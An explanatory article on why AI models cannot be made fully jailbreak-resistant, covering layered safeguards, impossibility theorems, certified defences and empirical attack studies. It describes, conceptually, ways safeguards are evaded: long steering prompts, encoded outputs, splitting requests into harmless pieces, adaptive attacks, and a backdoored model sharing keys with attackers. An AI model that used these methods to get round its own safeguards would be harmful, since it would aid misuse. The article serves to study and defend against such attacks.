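# Why No AI Model Is Fully Resistant to Jailbreaks, and How Governments Help Test the Safeguards

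## What is a jailbreak, and which safeguards is it meant to defeat?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it does what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The models discussed here are large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from huge quantities of text and can then write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Some of these abilities would be dangerous if misused, so developers add safeguards. A safeguard is any measure against misuse, including training the model to decline harmful requests, running separate programs that block them, monitoring traffic, banning accounts, and limiting who gets access.

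A jailbreak is any technique that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant to withhold. Getting a rude or absurd answer is not enough. The technique can be a single cleverly worded sentence, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the US company's tests of its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, also includes purpose-built software and pipelines of several AI models working together.

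### What a jailbreak is not

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or file and the model follows them while reading it for the user.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can remove a model's tendency to refuse. Because it changes the model itself, users no longer need special wording to get an answer it would have refused. Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. If a model stays on its developer's servers, an outsider would have to steal the parameters or misuse a fine-tuning service. Developers keep versions without the safety training for their own tests and call them "helpful-only" models.

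A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer places before every conversation. Users sometimes get a model to reveal it. The leak may embarrass the company or help someone plan an attack, but it doesn't by itself remove any safeguards.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user pastes a program into Claude Fable 5 and asks it to find a security flaw and write code that exploits the flaw. A defender might want that code to prove to a sceptical manager that the flaw is real, but a criminal would use it in an attack.

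The first thing that matters is whose account a request comes from. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released together on 9 June 2026, are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public, while Mythos 5 went at first to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. The same request could get a full answer if it came from one of their accounts. An account check covers a person's identity and past conduct, but not what they will type next. Identity is also hard to establish. When a US government order barred foreign nationals from using either model that June, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

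The next safeguard is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers it judges harmful. Anthropic's present system developed from the design that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. On chemical weapons, for example, it allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. They then used a helpful-only model to generate requests and answers of both kinds, and trained the classifiers on them. The input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers, so it can stop the request but has to predict what the answer would have contained. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the check on the Fable models covers everything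 the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's own message would not.

If the input classifier lets a request through, the model may still decline it because of its refusal training. Unlike a narrow filter, the model can consider the whole conversation. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already assembled. But refusal training misses some harmful requests even when the user makes little effort to get around it. With the outside safeguards switched off, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to about 97% of harmful test requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, according to the system card. That test used only single messages,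 while a determined attacker sends many.

An output classifier checks the model's answer as the model writes it. In the 2025 design, it estimated after every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the complete answer would be harmful, and cut the answer off once the estimate crossed a threshold. This catches harmful answers to innocent-looking questions. But the classifier read only the answer, and some answers make sense only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads both the question and the answer. Running a capable classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computation, so the system first used a screen that needed less. In one version, about a tenth of traffic went on to the more demanding check.

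Fable 5's cyber safeguards follow the same plan. The first screen, which takes little compute, is a probe, a small detector that analyzes the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a conversation. Whatever the probe flags goes to a separate language model, and the decision to block depends on both results. One system may therefore do both input and output classification.

The request for exploit code would very probably trigger these classifiers. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers such cyber requests instead, and the user is notified of the switch. For developers who connect to Fable 5 directly, the request is simply blocked unless they have set up a fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained at launch that Opus 4.8 is used because it is not capable of completing the riskiest requests.

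How much protection this gives depends on the capability gap between the two models, which varies by task. In the system card's test of writing exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. When the task was only to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may also refuse a user whom Fable 5 hands over.

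The fallback also makes mistakes less disruptive, and mistakes were common at launch. The day after the release, asking "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model in a test described in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic had deliberately accepted many such false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, as a safety margin. In August 2026 it retrained the biology classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

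For Fable 5 and models of similar ability, Anthropic requires all traffic, including business customers', to be kept for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss these attacks, but a reviewer can compare a month of requests. Review can't undo an answer the model has already given, but it can lead to a repaired classifier or a ban. A ban makes the attacker start again under another name, but it doesn't stop other people from using a technique the attacker has already shared.

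None of these layers is reliable alone, so developers combine them in the hope that an attacker who gets past one will run into the next. Engineers call this defence in depth. Sharma and colleagues compare it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little more. For example, if a cooking assistant's maker has forbidden it to discuss desserts, an odd phrasing might get a recipe for lemon tart out of it but fail for ice cream, trifle and every other dessert. A universal jailbreak would make the assistant discuss any dessert, for instance through a paragraph that can be pasted in front of any question.

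A "universal" jailbreak is universal within one domain. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the "vast majority" of queries in a field and draws out detailed, specific harmful information, in effect turning the model into one without safeguards. A jailbreak that is universal for cyberattack queries might not work on biology queries.

The line between a narrow and a universal jailbreak is partly a convention. Cunningham and colleagues restate the definition of a universal jailbreak as one that works on "a majority" of the target queries. When they report results, however, they use "universal" only for an attack that got the model to answer all eight of their test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They classified an attack that succeeded on six of the eight as a "high-risk vulnerability". A statement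 that testers found no universal jailbreak can therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

Whether a jailbreak is universal or works only once matters most for attackers who know little. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs detailed help with nearly all of them and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works once, for one step, leaves a novice stuck on the others, while a universal jailbreak could get them help with the whole process.

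### Why weapons and hacking get the most protection

Developers judge misuse largely by uplift, which is how much more a model enables an attacker to do than search engines, textbooks and other available tools would. A model that only repeats information found in any library adds little uplift, however unpleasant the subject. Expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is scarce, and one successful attack could kill a great many people.

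Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches the upper one if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold. It judged that the model falls short of the upper one, but with much less confidence than for earlier models.

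Cyberattacks are on the list for somewhat different reasons. Far more people want to commit them, many for money, and a capable model makes them easier and cheaper. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Knowledge in both fields is "dual use", meaning that it can serve good or bad ends. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked every request for such knowledge would shut out legitimate researchers, while one that allowed every request would also help people who intend harm.

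Two government bodies test safeguards in these fields. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. It studies what advanced models can do and red-teams their safeguards, which means attacking them as an adversary would, with the developer's permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. It evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers and focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before it was renamed CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put at about one-eighth of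 UK AISI's.

### The claim that no model is immune

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it "suspects" that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since it was protesting against an order that a reported jailbreak had prompted. But it had already called it "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks" at the launch three days earlier, and in January Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, had written that "no defenses are perfectly robust". These statements are all one company's considered opinion, so evidence has to come from elsewhere as well.

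The claim also has three versions, which are easy to run together.

Nobody has yet built a model that is immune to jailbreaks. This claim covers only models built so far, and one confirmed jailbreak of each is enough to support it. Anthropic asserts it when it writes that every safeguard in use across the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. A model with no known jailbreak is harder to classify, because it may be immune or too few people may have attacked it.

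One version of the claim is that nobody can build an immune model with present methods. Anthropic's statement belongs to this version because it includes the word "currently". Establishing it requires an explanation of why refusal training and classifiers still leave gaps after competent people have worked hard to close them. A list of broken models is not enough, because each might have failed through haste or a correctable mistake. A new technique could also make the claim false tomorrow even if it is true today.

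One possible claim is that nobody can ever build a model immune to jailbreaks. By 30 June Anthropic had moved close to this, writing without the qualifier "currently" that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust". A claim about every possible model needs something like a proof, and its terms need to be defined carefully. It has to be limited to models that remain worth using, since a program that refuses every request is immune but useless. It also has to specify whether a single narrow jailbreak counts against a model or only a universal one does, because preventing every narrow jailbreak is much harder.

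## Can it be proved that no model is immune to jailbreaks?

Nobody has proved that every useful AI model can be jailbroken. Since 2023, researchers have proved several narrower theorems, each ruling out one kind of guarantee under particular assumptions. Some of those assumptions fit deployed systems fairly well, but others apply only to systems that nobody has built.

### Rare behaviour that a prompt can bring out

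Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider a model with no outside filters. They treat it as a mixture of two sources of text, an unwanted component P₋ that behaves badly and a component P₊ that behaves well. Before any prompt, the unwanted component has weight α, so the probability of any text is

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Safety training makes α small. But a language model continues a text in the manner of whatever source would probably have written it, so a prompt changes the weights. After a prompt s, the weight of the unwanted component is

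w(s) = αP₋(s) / [αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. If P₋ is much more likely than P₊ to produce the prompt, the weight shifts towards P₋.

Suppose α is 10⁻⁶ and each sentence of the prompt supplies 0.5 nats of evidence. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and half a nat means that the sentence is about 1.65 times as likely to come from P₋ as from P₊. The odds start at roughly one to a million. To reach a weight of 99%, or odds of 99 to one, the prompt has to multiply them by about 99 million. The natural logarithm of 99 million is 18.4, and 18.4 divided by 0.5 is 36.8, so 37 sentences are enough. If better training made the behaviour a million times rarer, an attacker would need only 28 more sentences, because the required prompt length grows with log(1/α).

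The theorem scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It assumes that the unwanted component's average score is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt, and that sentences drawn from this component keep supplying more than β nats of information each on average. Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero, some prompt of about (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Training that makes a behaviour rarer lowers α and so lengthens this prompt, but doesn't rule it out unless α reaches exactly zero.

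Some common precautions also lengthen the text an attacker needs but don't prevent the attack. If the developer puts its own instructions before every conversation, the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs log(n)/β more sentences. In the example above, that is 14 more sentences for a thousand answers.

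Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. Text sampled from the copy made the original model behave badly too within about three sentences, close to the theory's prediction. They tested for traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which a model can show in a single sentence. The theorem covers only the next sentence, whereas instructions for a weapon have to be correct over many pages.

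The result also depends on the assumption about β, that evidence keeps accumulating at a steady rate. One can always write a model as a mixture of two components, but that doesn't guarantee this. If each new sentence supplies less evidence than the one before, the required prompt length can grow much faster than log(1/α).

The theorem does not cover external filters. P describes what the model writes after it receives a prompt, but a classifier can block the prompt before it reaches the model or block the answer afterwards. Unlike choosing the best of n answers, which always returns one of them, a classifier can withhold them all. A classifier could also look for the prompts used in the theorem, because they consist of text that a well-behaved source would be very unlikely to produce.

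### Judging what a text means or does

A filter outside the model has to work out what a text means, or what it would do if someone used it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that no method can do this correctly for every computer program. The paper relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no algorithm can always decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behaviour, unless every program has it or none does. For example, a program can delay its harmful step until some other calculation finishes. A filter that could always tell whether the harmful step would happen could therefore also tell whether any given calculation ever finishes. Mathematicians have long known that this "halting problem" has no general solution.

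Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers and models, because real computers have finite memory and real models produce texts of limited length. They therefore prove another result for such texts. A forbidden text rewritten in code keeps its meaning for a reader who can reverse the code. If the model can apply any code a user describes, and the filter sees only the answer, then any answer might be an encoded forbidden text, so the filter has to either block everything or allow everything.

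This standard is very strict because an answer counts as forbidden if it could be a disguised forbidden answer, however unlikely that is. The result also depends on the filter not seeing the question. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply to methods that consider both sides of the conversation, as the "exchange" classifier of Cunningham and colleagues does.

The last argument applies to any rule that judges texts one at a time, even a simple list of banned words. A user can request harmless pieces separately and combine them into something harmful. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, but many of its functions are also needed in legitimate software. A filter that checks each request separately cannot determine what the pieces are for. Even a system limited to two permitted answers can leak harmful text, because each answer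 can carry one bit of information and enough bits can encode any text.

The attacker has to know how the pieces fit together, though. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet has in a sense supplied every forbidden document, but only to someone who already knows the text. The argument is therefore most worrying when attackers have a good plan with a few gaps, and much less so when they are novices. The argument also depends on nobody comparing the requests, which Anthropic is trying to do by retaining Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

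Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, worked out exactly when a filter can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted. For a model that can produce every possible string of text, such a filter exists if and only if the policy is "decidable", which means that some algorithm can always tell whether a text breaks it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not. For an undecidable policy, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts, and a filter that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted texts.

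A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues show that for any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks ordinary traffic less often than that. They also show that a perfect filter exists whenever outputs have a maximum length, because the forbidden outputs then form a finite list. But no general procedure can produce that filter from the policy and the length limit. A filter that does let some forbidden texts through may also have a tiny average error and still do badly against an attacker, who looks for the texts it gets wrong.

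The undecidability results apply more directly to hacking than to weapons, because a machine follows code exactly. To extend the results to instructions for a person, Amer and colleagues would have to assume a reader who carries out any program without error and with unlimited time and memory, and they say explicitly that this is not a theorem about persuasion. It is hard to determine whether a page of chemistry would help a poisoner, but nobody has shown that the question is undecidable.

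No filter can always tell from a program's code whether it will, say, delete a company's backups. But a monitor that sees every action as the program runs, and can stop each one, can enforce a ban on deleting backups perfectly. This helps when an AI agent acts on a system its owner controls, but not when a user copies exploit code and runs it somewhere else.

The broadest claim of a proof comes from NIST, the US government's standards institute. On 9 June 2026 it announced a mathematical proof that some adversarial prompt can always get past any fixed set of guardrails. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by the NIST scientist Vassilev (2025), adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics.

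The formal result is much narrower than the announcement. It shows that no automatic checker can verify every true statement about the lengths of the shortest programs that could print forbidden prompts. A filter can block a prompt without verifying any such statement. A filter that blocks every prompt satisfies the theorem's conditions, and no prompt evades it, so Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from his proof. His practical advice to keep looking for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover from failures is sensible with or without the theorem.

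### Filters with less computing power than the model

Developers run filters on every request, so they want filters that use much less compute than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines what an attacker could gain from this difference. Its main theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell apart from the innocent ones.

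The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that its sender can make quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computation, even with many processors working at once. Cryptographers have good candidates, the original of which, from 1996, relies on a long calculation with very large numbers that seems to allow no shortcuts. Newer ones rely on problems that may also withstand quantum computers. But nobody has proved that any of these puzzles is as hard to open as it appears.

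The theorem proves that there exists a language model with this weakness, but it doesn't show that Claude, ChatGPT or any other existing model has it. Ball and colleagues designed a model for the proof, and they admit that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". They respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real ones. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity.

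They extend the result to stronger filters, but only by assuming that the model secretly shares a key with the attacker or publishes one for attackers to use. Under that assumption, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can detect the harmful prompts. Somebody would have to design such a model to work against its owner, which is a serious worry but a different one from jailbreaking.

A separate theorem covers filters on the model's answers. For every model, there exist a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the argument in more general terms, which make it easier to see that the proof replaces the standard of harm along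 with the model. Exchanges that counted as innocent under the old standard count as harmful under the new one. Ball and colleagues note that answers are easy to filter where harm is easy to recognise. The harder cases they have in mind include a complex business plan that quietly discriminates against some customers. A working exploit or a synthesis route is usually easier to recognise.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented the work as covering every filter-based system, present and future, which is more than the theorem proves. But the article also gives evidence that the gap in computing power matters in practice. Jaiden Fairoze of the University of California, Berkeley, and his collaborators used that gap to get forbidden answers from commercial models including Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Their experiment shows that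 those filters were too weak for the models behind them, but not that a better filter would fail in the same way.

Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, and that a safeguard needs access to the model's internals. Fable 5's defences partly meet that condition, because their first screen is a probe of the model's internals. Refusal training also sits inside the model and can use all of its computing power. Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to a model without filters, and Ball and colleagues' main theorem applies to filters without access to the model, so neither covers a system that combines refusal training with a probe.

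### Staying useful while blocking harm

Other theorems published in 2026 are meant to show that safety and usefulness conflict. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) examines a "wrapper", a program that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. Ideally, a wrapper would rewrite similar prompts in similar ways, leave safe prompts alone and make every result safe. The paper proves that no wrapper can do all three if the possible prompts form a connected space, with no gaps between them.

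The proof uses a series of safe prompts that come ever closer to the line between safe and unsafe. The wrapper leaves each of them unchanged. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave unchanged the prompt they approach, which lies exactly on the line and so is not strictly safe. The authors have checked the mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

A prompt on the line may be barely objectionable, however. Clearly unsafe prompts are certain to get through only if harm rises steeply enough near the line, compared with how far the wrapper can reduce it. Bhatt and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover defences such as safety training, classifiers that block, filters on answers and human review, which are nearly everything described in the previous section. It does not apply to classifiers because they can switch abruptly from passing prompts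 to blocking them. The paper also has a version for finite sets of prompts, which needs no assumption about gaps. In that version, a wrapper that makes everything safe must rewrite some different prompts identically and so lose information. That loss is desirable when one of the prompts asks for a weapon.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single setting of a model's parameters can exactly match one target on a region of harmful inputs and a different target on a region of harmless ones. The proof treats the model and both targets as analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any small region determine their values everywhere else. Fixing the model's behaviour on harmful inputs therefore fixes it on harmless inputs too. But the proof rules out only an exact match, and a developer would be satisfied with a very close one. An analytic function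 can come as close as one likes to two different targets on two separate regions.

### Models that really are immune

A model that refuses everything is immune to jailbreaks. So is a model that can only return answers from a list people have checked in advance, but such a model is not very useful.

A capable model may lack the dangerous knowledge. A jailbreak can make a model give help it would otherwise withhold, but it cannot extract facts the model never learned. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which it first learns.

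Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on what was left. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing. The models kept their useful abilities, but much of the harmful capability also remained.

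*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, found that language models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, so a model with a search tool may find much of what the filter removed. A model that is good enough at research might also work some of it out.

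The latest results concern protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from text. On 26 October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models is "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, describes an experiment that removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting the structure of viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, especially for viruses that infect humans, but stayed about as good on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. However, fine-tuning on the missing virus families restored the lost performance, and even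 for the largest models this took only about $80 of time on H100 chips.

Filtering therefore gives an open-weight protein model little lasting protection against anyone who has the missing data. It could do more for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where outsiders may only be able to prompt it, as long as the missing knowledge is hard to supply in a prompt. This looks more promising for biology than for hacking, because much of the danger in biology comes from a few specialised topics, while finding flaws in software takes skills that are hard to separate from those needed to write it well.

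### A jailbreak can exist and be very hard to find

Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but people still consider encryption secure because finding the key by trial and error would take far too long. Jailbreaks could be similarly hard to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and a proof that one of them works would not help anyone find it.

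The theorems provide little information about how hard it is to find a working jailbreak. Wolf and colleagues' method needs text sampled from the unwanted component, which an outsider doesn't have. They used a fine-tuned stand-in instead, which worked against a small open-weight model with no filters. Ball and colleagues show that harmful prompts are easy to produce for the model they designed, but their result doesn't establish how much effort any other model would require. Vassilev stresses that his proof doesn't include a method for constructing jailbreaks. NIST describes the aim of defence as making new exploits require more resources than attackers have. Finding out how close developers have come to that requires experiments on real systems.

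### What certified defences guarantee

Some researchers have instead tried to prove that a defence works. In the best-known method, called smoothing, the system makes many copies of a prompt, alters each copy at random, and combines the model's responses. An attack that depends on exact wording will fail on most of the copies.

As a simplified example, suppose the system receives a harmful prompt of 100 words. It makes many copies that each keep 10 words chosen at random, and it refuses the prompt if most of the copies lead to a refusal. For the original prompt, every copy does. If an attacker then changes six words, about 52% of the copies will contain none of the changed words and will still lead to refusals, so the system will refuse the prompt whatever the new words are. If the attacker changes seven words, only about 47% of the copies are unaffected. The attack may still fail, but its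 failure is no longer guaranteed.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, developed a certificate of this kind. They protect the fixed structure of the prompt from damage and train the model to understand prompts with missing words. On Meta's Llama-3, their method cut the success rate of one class of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The system kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that damage individual characters. The drop to 1.2% is an experimental result for particular attacks, while the certificate covers only variants of a prompt that differ from it in a limited number of tokens.

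Other certificates depend on assumptions about the attacks. SmoothLLM, the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, assumed that an attack fails completely once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. As more characters changed, the success rate of real attacks fell gradually and didn't drop to zero. The paper replaces the certificate with a weaker one, which shows only that the defence will probably work and has to be fitted to data on known attacks. The success rate of a new kind of attack might not fall in the same way.

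*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a method that works with any language model, without access to its internals. It also reports success against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will stop attacks nobody has tried.

The bigger difficulty is that certificates based on small changes measure distance in words or characters, while harm depends on meaning. Someone can make the same request in another language or in an entirely different sentence, changing every word. A certificate that allows for six changed words doesn't cover the new version.

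## Why do safeguards fail in practice?

Like certified defences, refusal training can fail when an attacker puts a request in an unfamiliar form. Developers teach a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests and rewarding it for declining them. They then rely on it to refuse harmful requests it has not seen. But the model learned its abilities from far more text, and more varied text, so it can understand many kinds of request that its refusal training did not cover.

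### Abilities that refusal training doesn't reach

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes two reasons safeguards fail. The first is "mismatched generalization", in which a model may answer a harmful request because it can read the request's form but its safety training never included that form. The second is "competing objectives". Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict.

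Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks, which they tested on the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 that came from the companies' own red-teaming. Those 32 should have been the hardest, because the developers had used such requests to guide their safety training. But the researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, without checking whether it was correct.

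Safeguards have improved since 2023. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, reports that developers have become better at adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and then train it to refuse whatever got through. Newer models also reason before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to notice a trick, and the best-protected ones have classifiers around them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons in November 2026 at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These tests differ from the 2023 ones, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is clearly large.

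A model's very low rate of compliance with direct harmful requests is almost no evidence of how it will behave under attack. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when the testers asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they used one short, reusable jailbreak (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

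Developers can't close the gap by training on every known trick, because attackers can combine them. In FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources, that can be put together in more than 100 million valid ways. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model resists one at a time can still work in combination, and attributes this to the mismatch that Wei and colleagues described.

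Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, because a larger model gains new abilities that its safety training also has to cover. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model. The cost of such safeguards is one reason developers are interested in probes.

### Defences that stand still while attackers adapt

An attacker can try a safeguard, see what gets through, and revise the attack, while the safeguard stays the same until its developer updates it. Many researchers nevertheless test a new defence on a fixed list of attack prompts that were written before the defence existed and so were not designed to get around it.

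In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work from three automated approaches and human red-teaming. The automated approaches had generous computing power and adjusted their attempts in response to feedback. The human red-teaming took place through an online competition with more than 500 participants.

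Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two that add protective instructions to the prompt let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list, but over 95% of the adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Three of the four separate filters missed over 90% of attacks, and the best missed 71%. The team also compared people with one of the automated methods on a subset of the tests. The automated method succeeded in 69% of cases, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

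These results don't show that every deployed system is equally weak. Only two of the 12 defences were aimed mainly at jailbreaks, and most of the others were meant to stop prompt injection. The filters were mostly small classifiers, and the automated attacker could see how confident each filter was, which a commercial service can hide. Nasr and colleagues also tested whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. But the study does undermine the usual evidence for a new defence, because a defence could stop nearly every attack on a fixed list and still fail almost completely after a few more steps by the attacker.

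Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found the same thing on a smaller scale. One of their safeguards, a probe, scored 0.93 at distinguishing ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had optimised against it. A separate guard model did much better, letting through 3% of one kind of attack but 19% of another, even though the second attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget. The target was Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open-weight model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but a safeguard's failure rate still depends on who is attacking it.

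Attackers also get more than one try. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that prompt injections still succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten attempts. If attempts were independent, even a 1.4% success rate per attempt would give an attacker about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. The chance could be lower, because some requests fail every time and a run of suspicious prompts may get the account banned, or higher, because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal.

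### Requests that serve attack and defence alike

Some harmful requests get through without any trick because they are worded exactly like legitimate ones. This is normal in cybersecurity, where defenders test their own systems with the tools that criminals use.

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories into which its cyber classifiers are supposed to sort requests.

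| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
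| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; secure coding; installing patches; analysing malware | Allow |

Even the prohibited category includes some of defenders' own work. Security teams regularly practise evading detection, for instance, but Anthropic bans help with this because it judges that attackers would gain far more than defenders.

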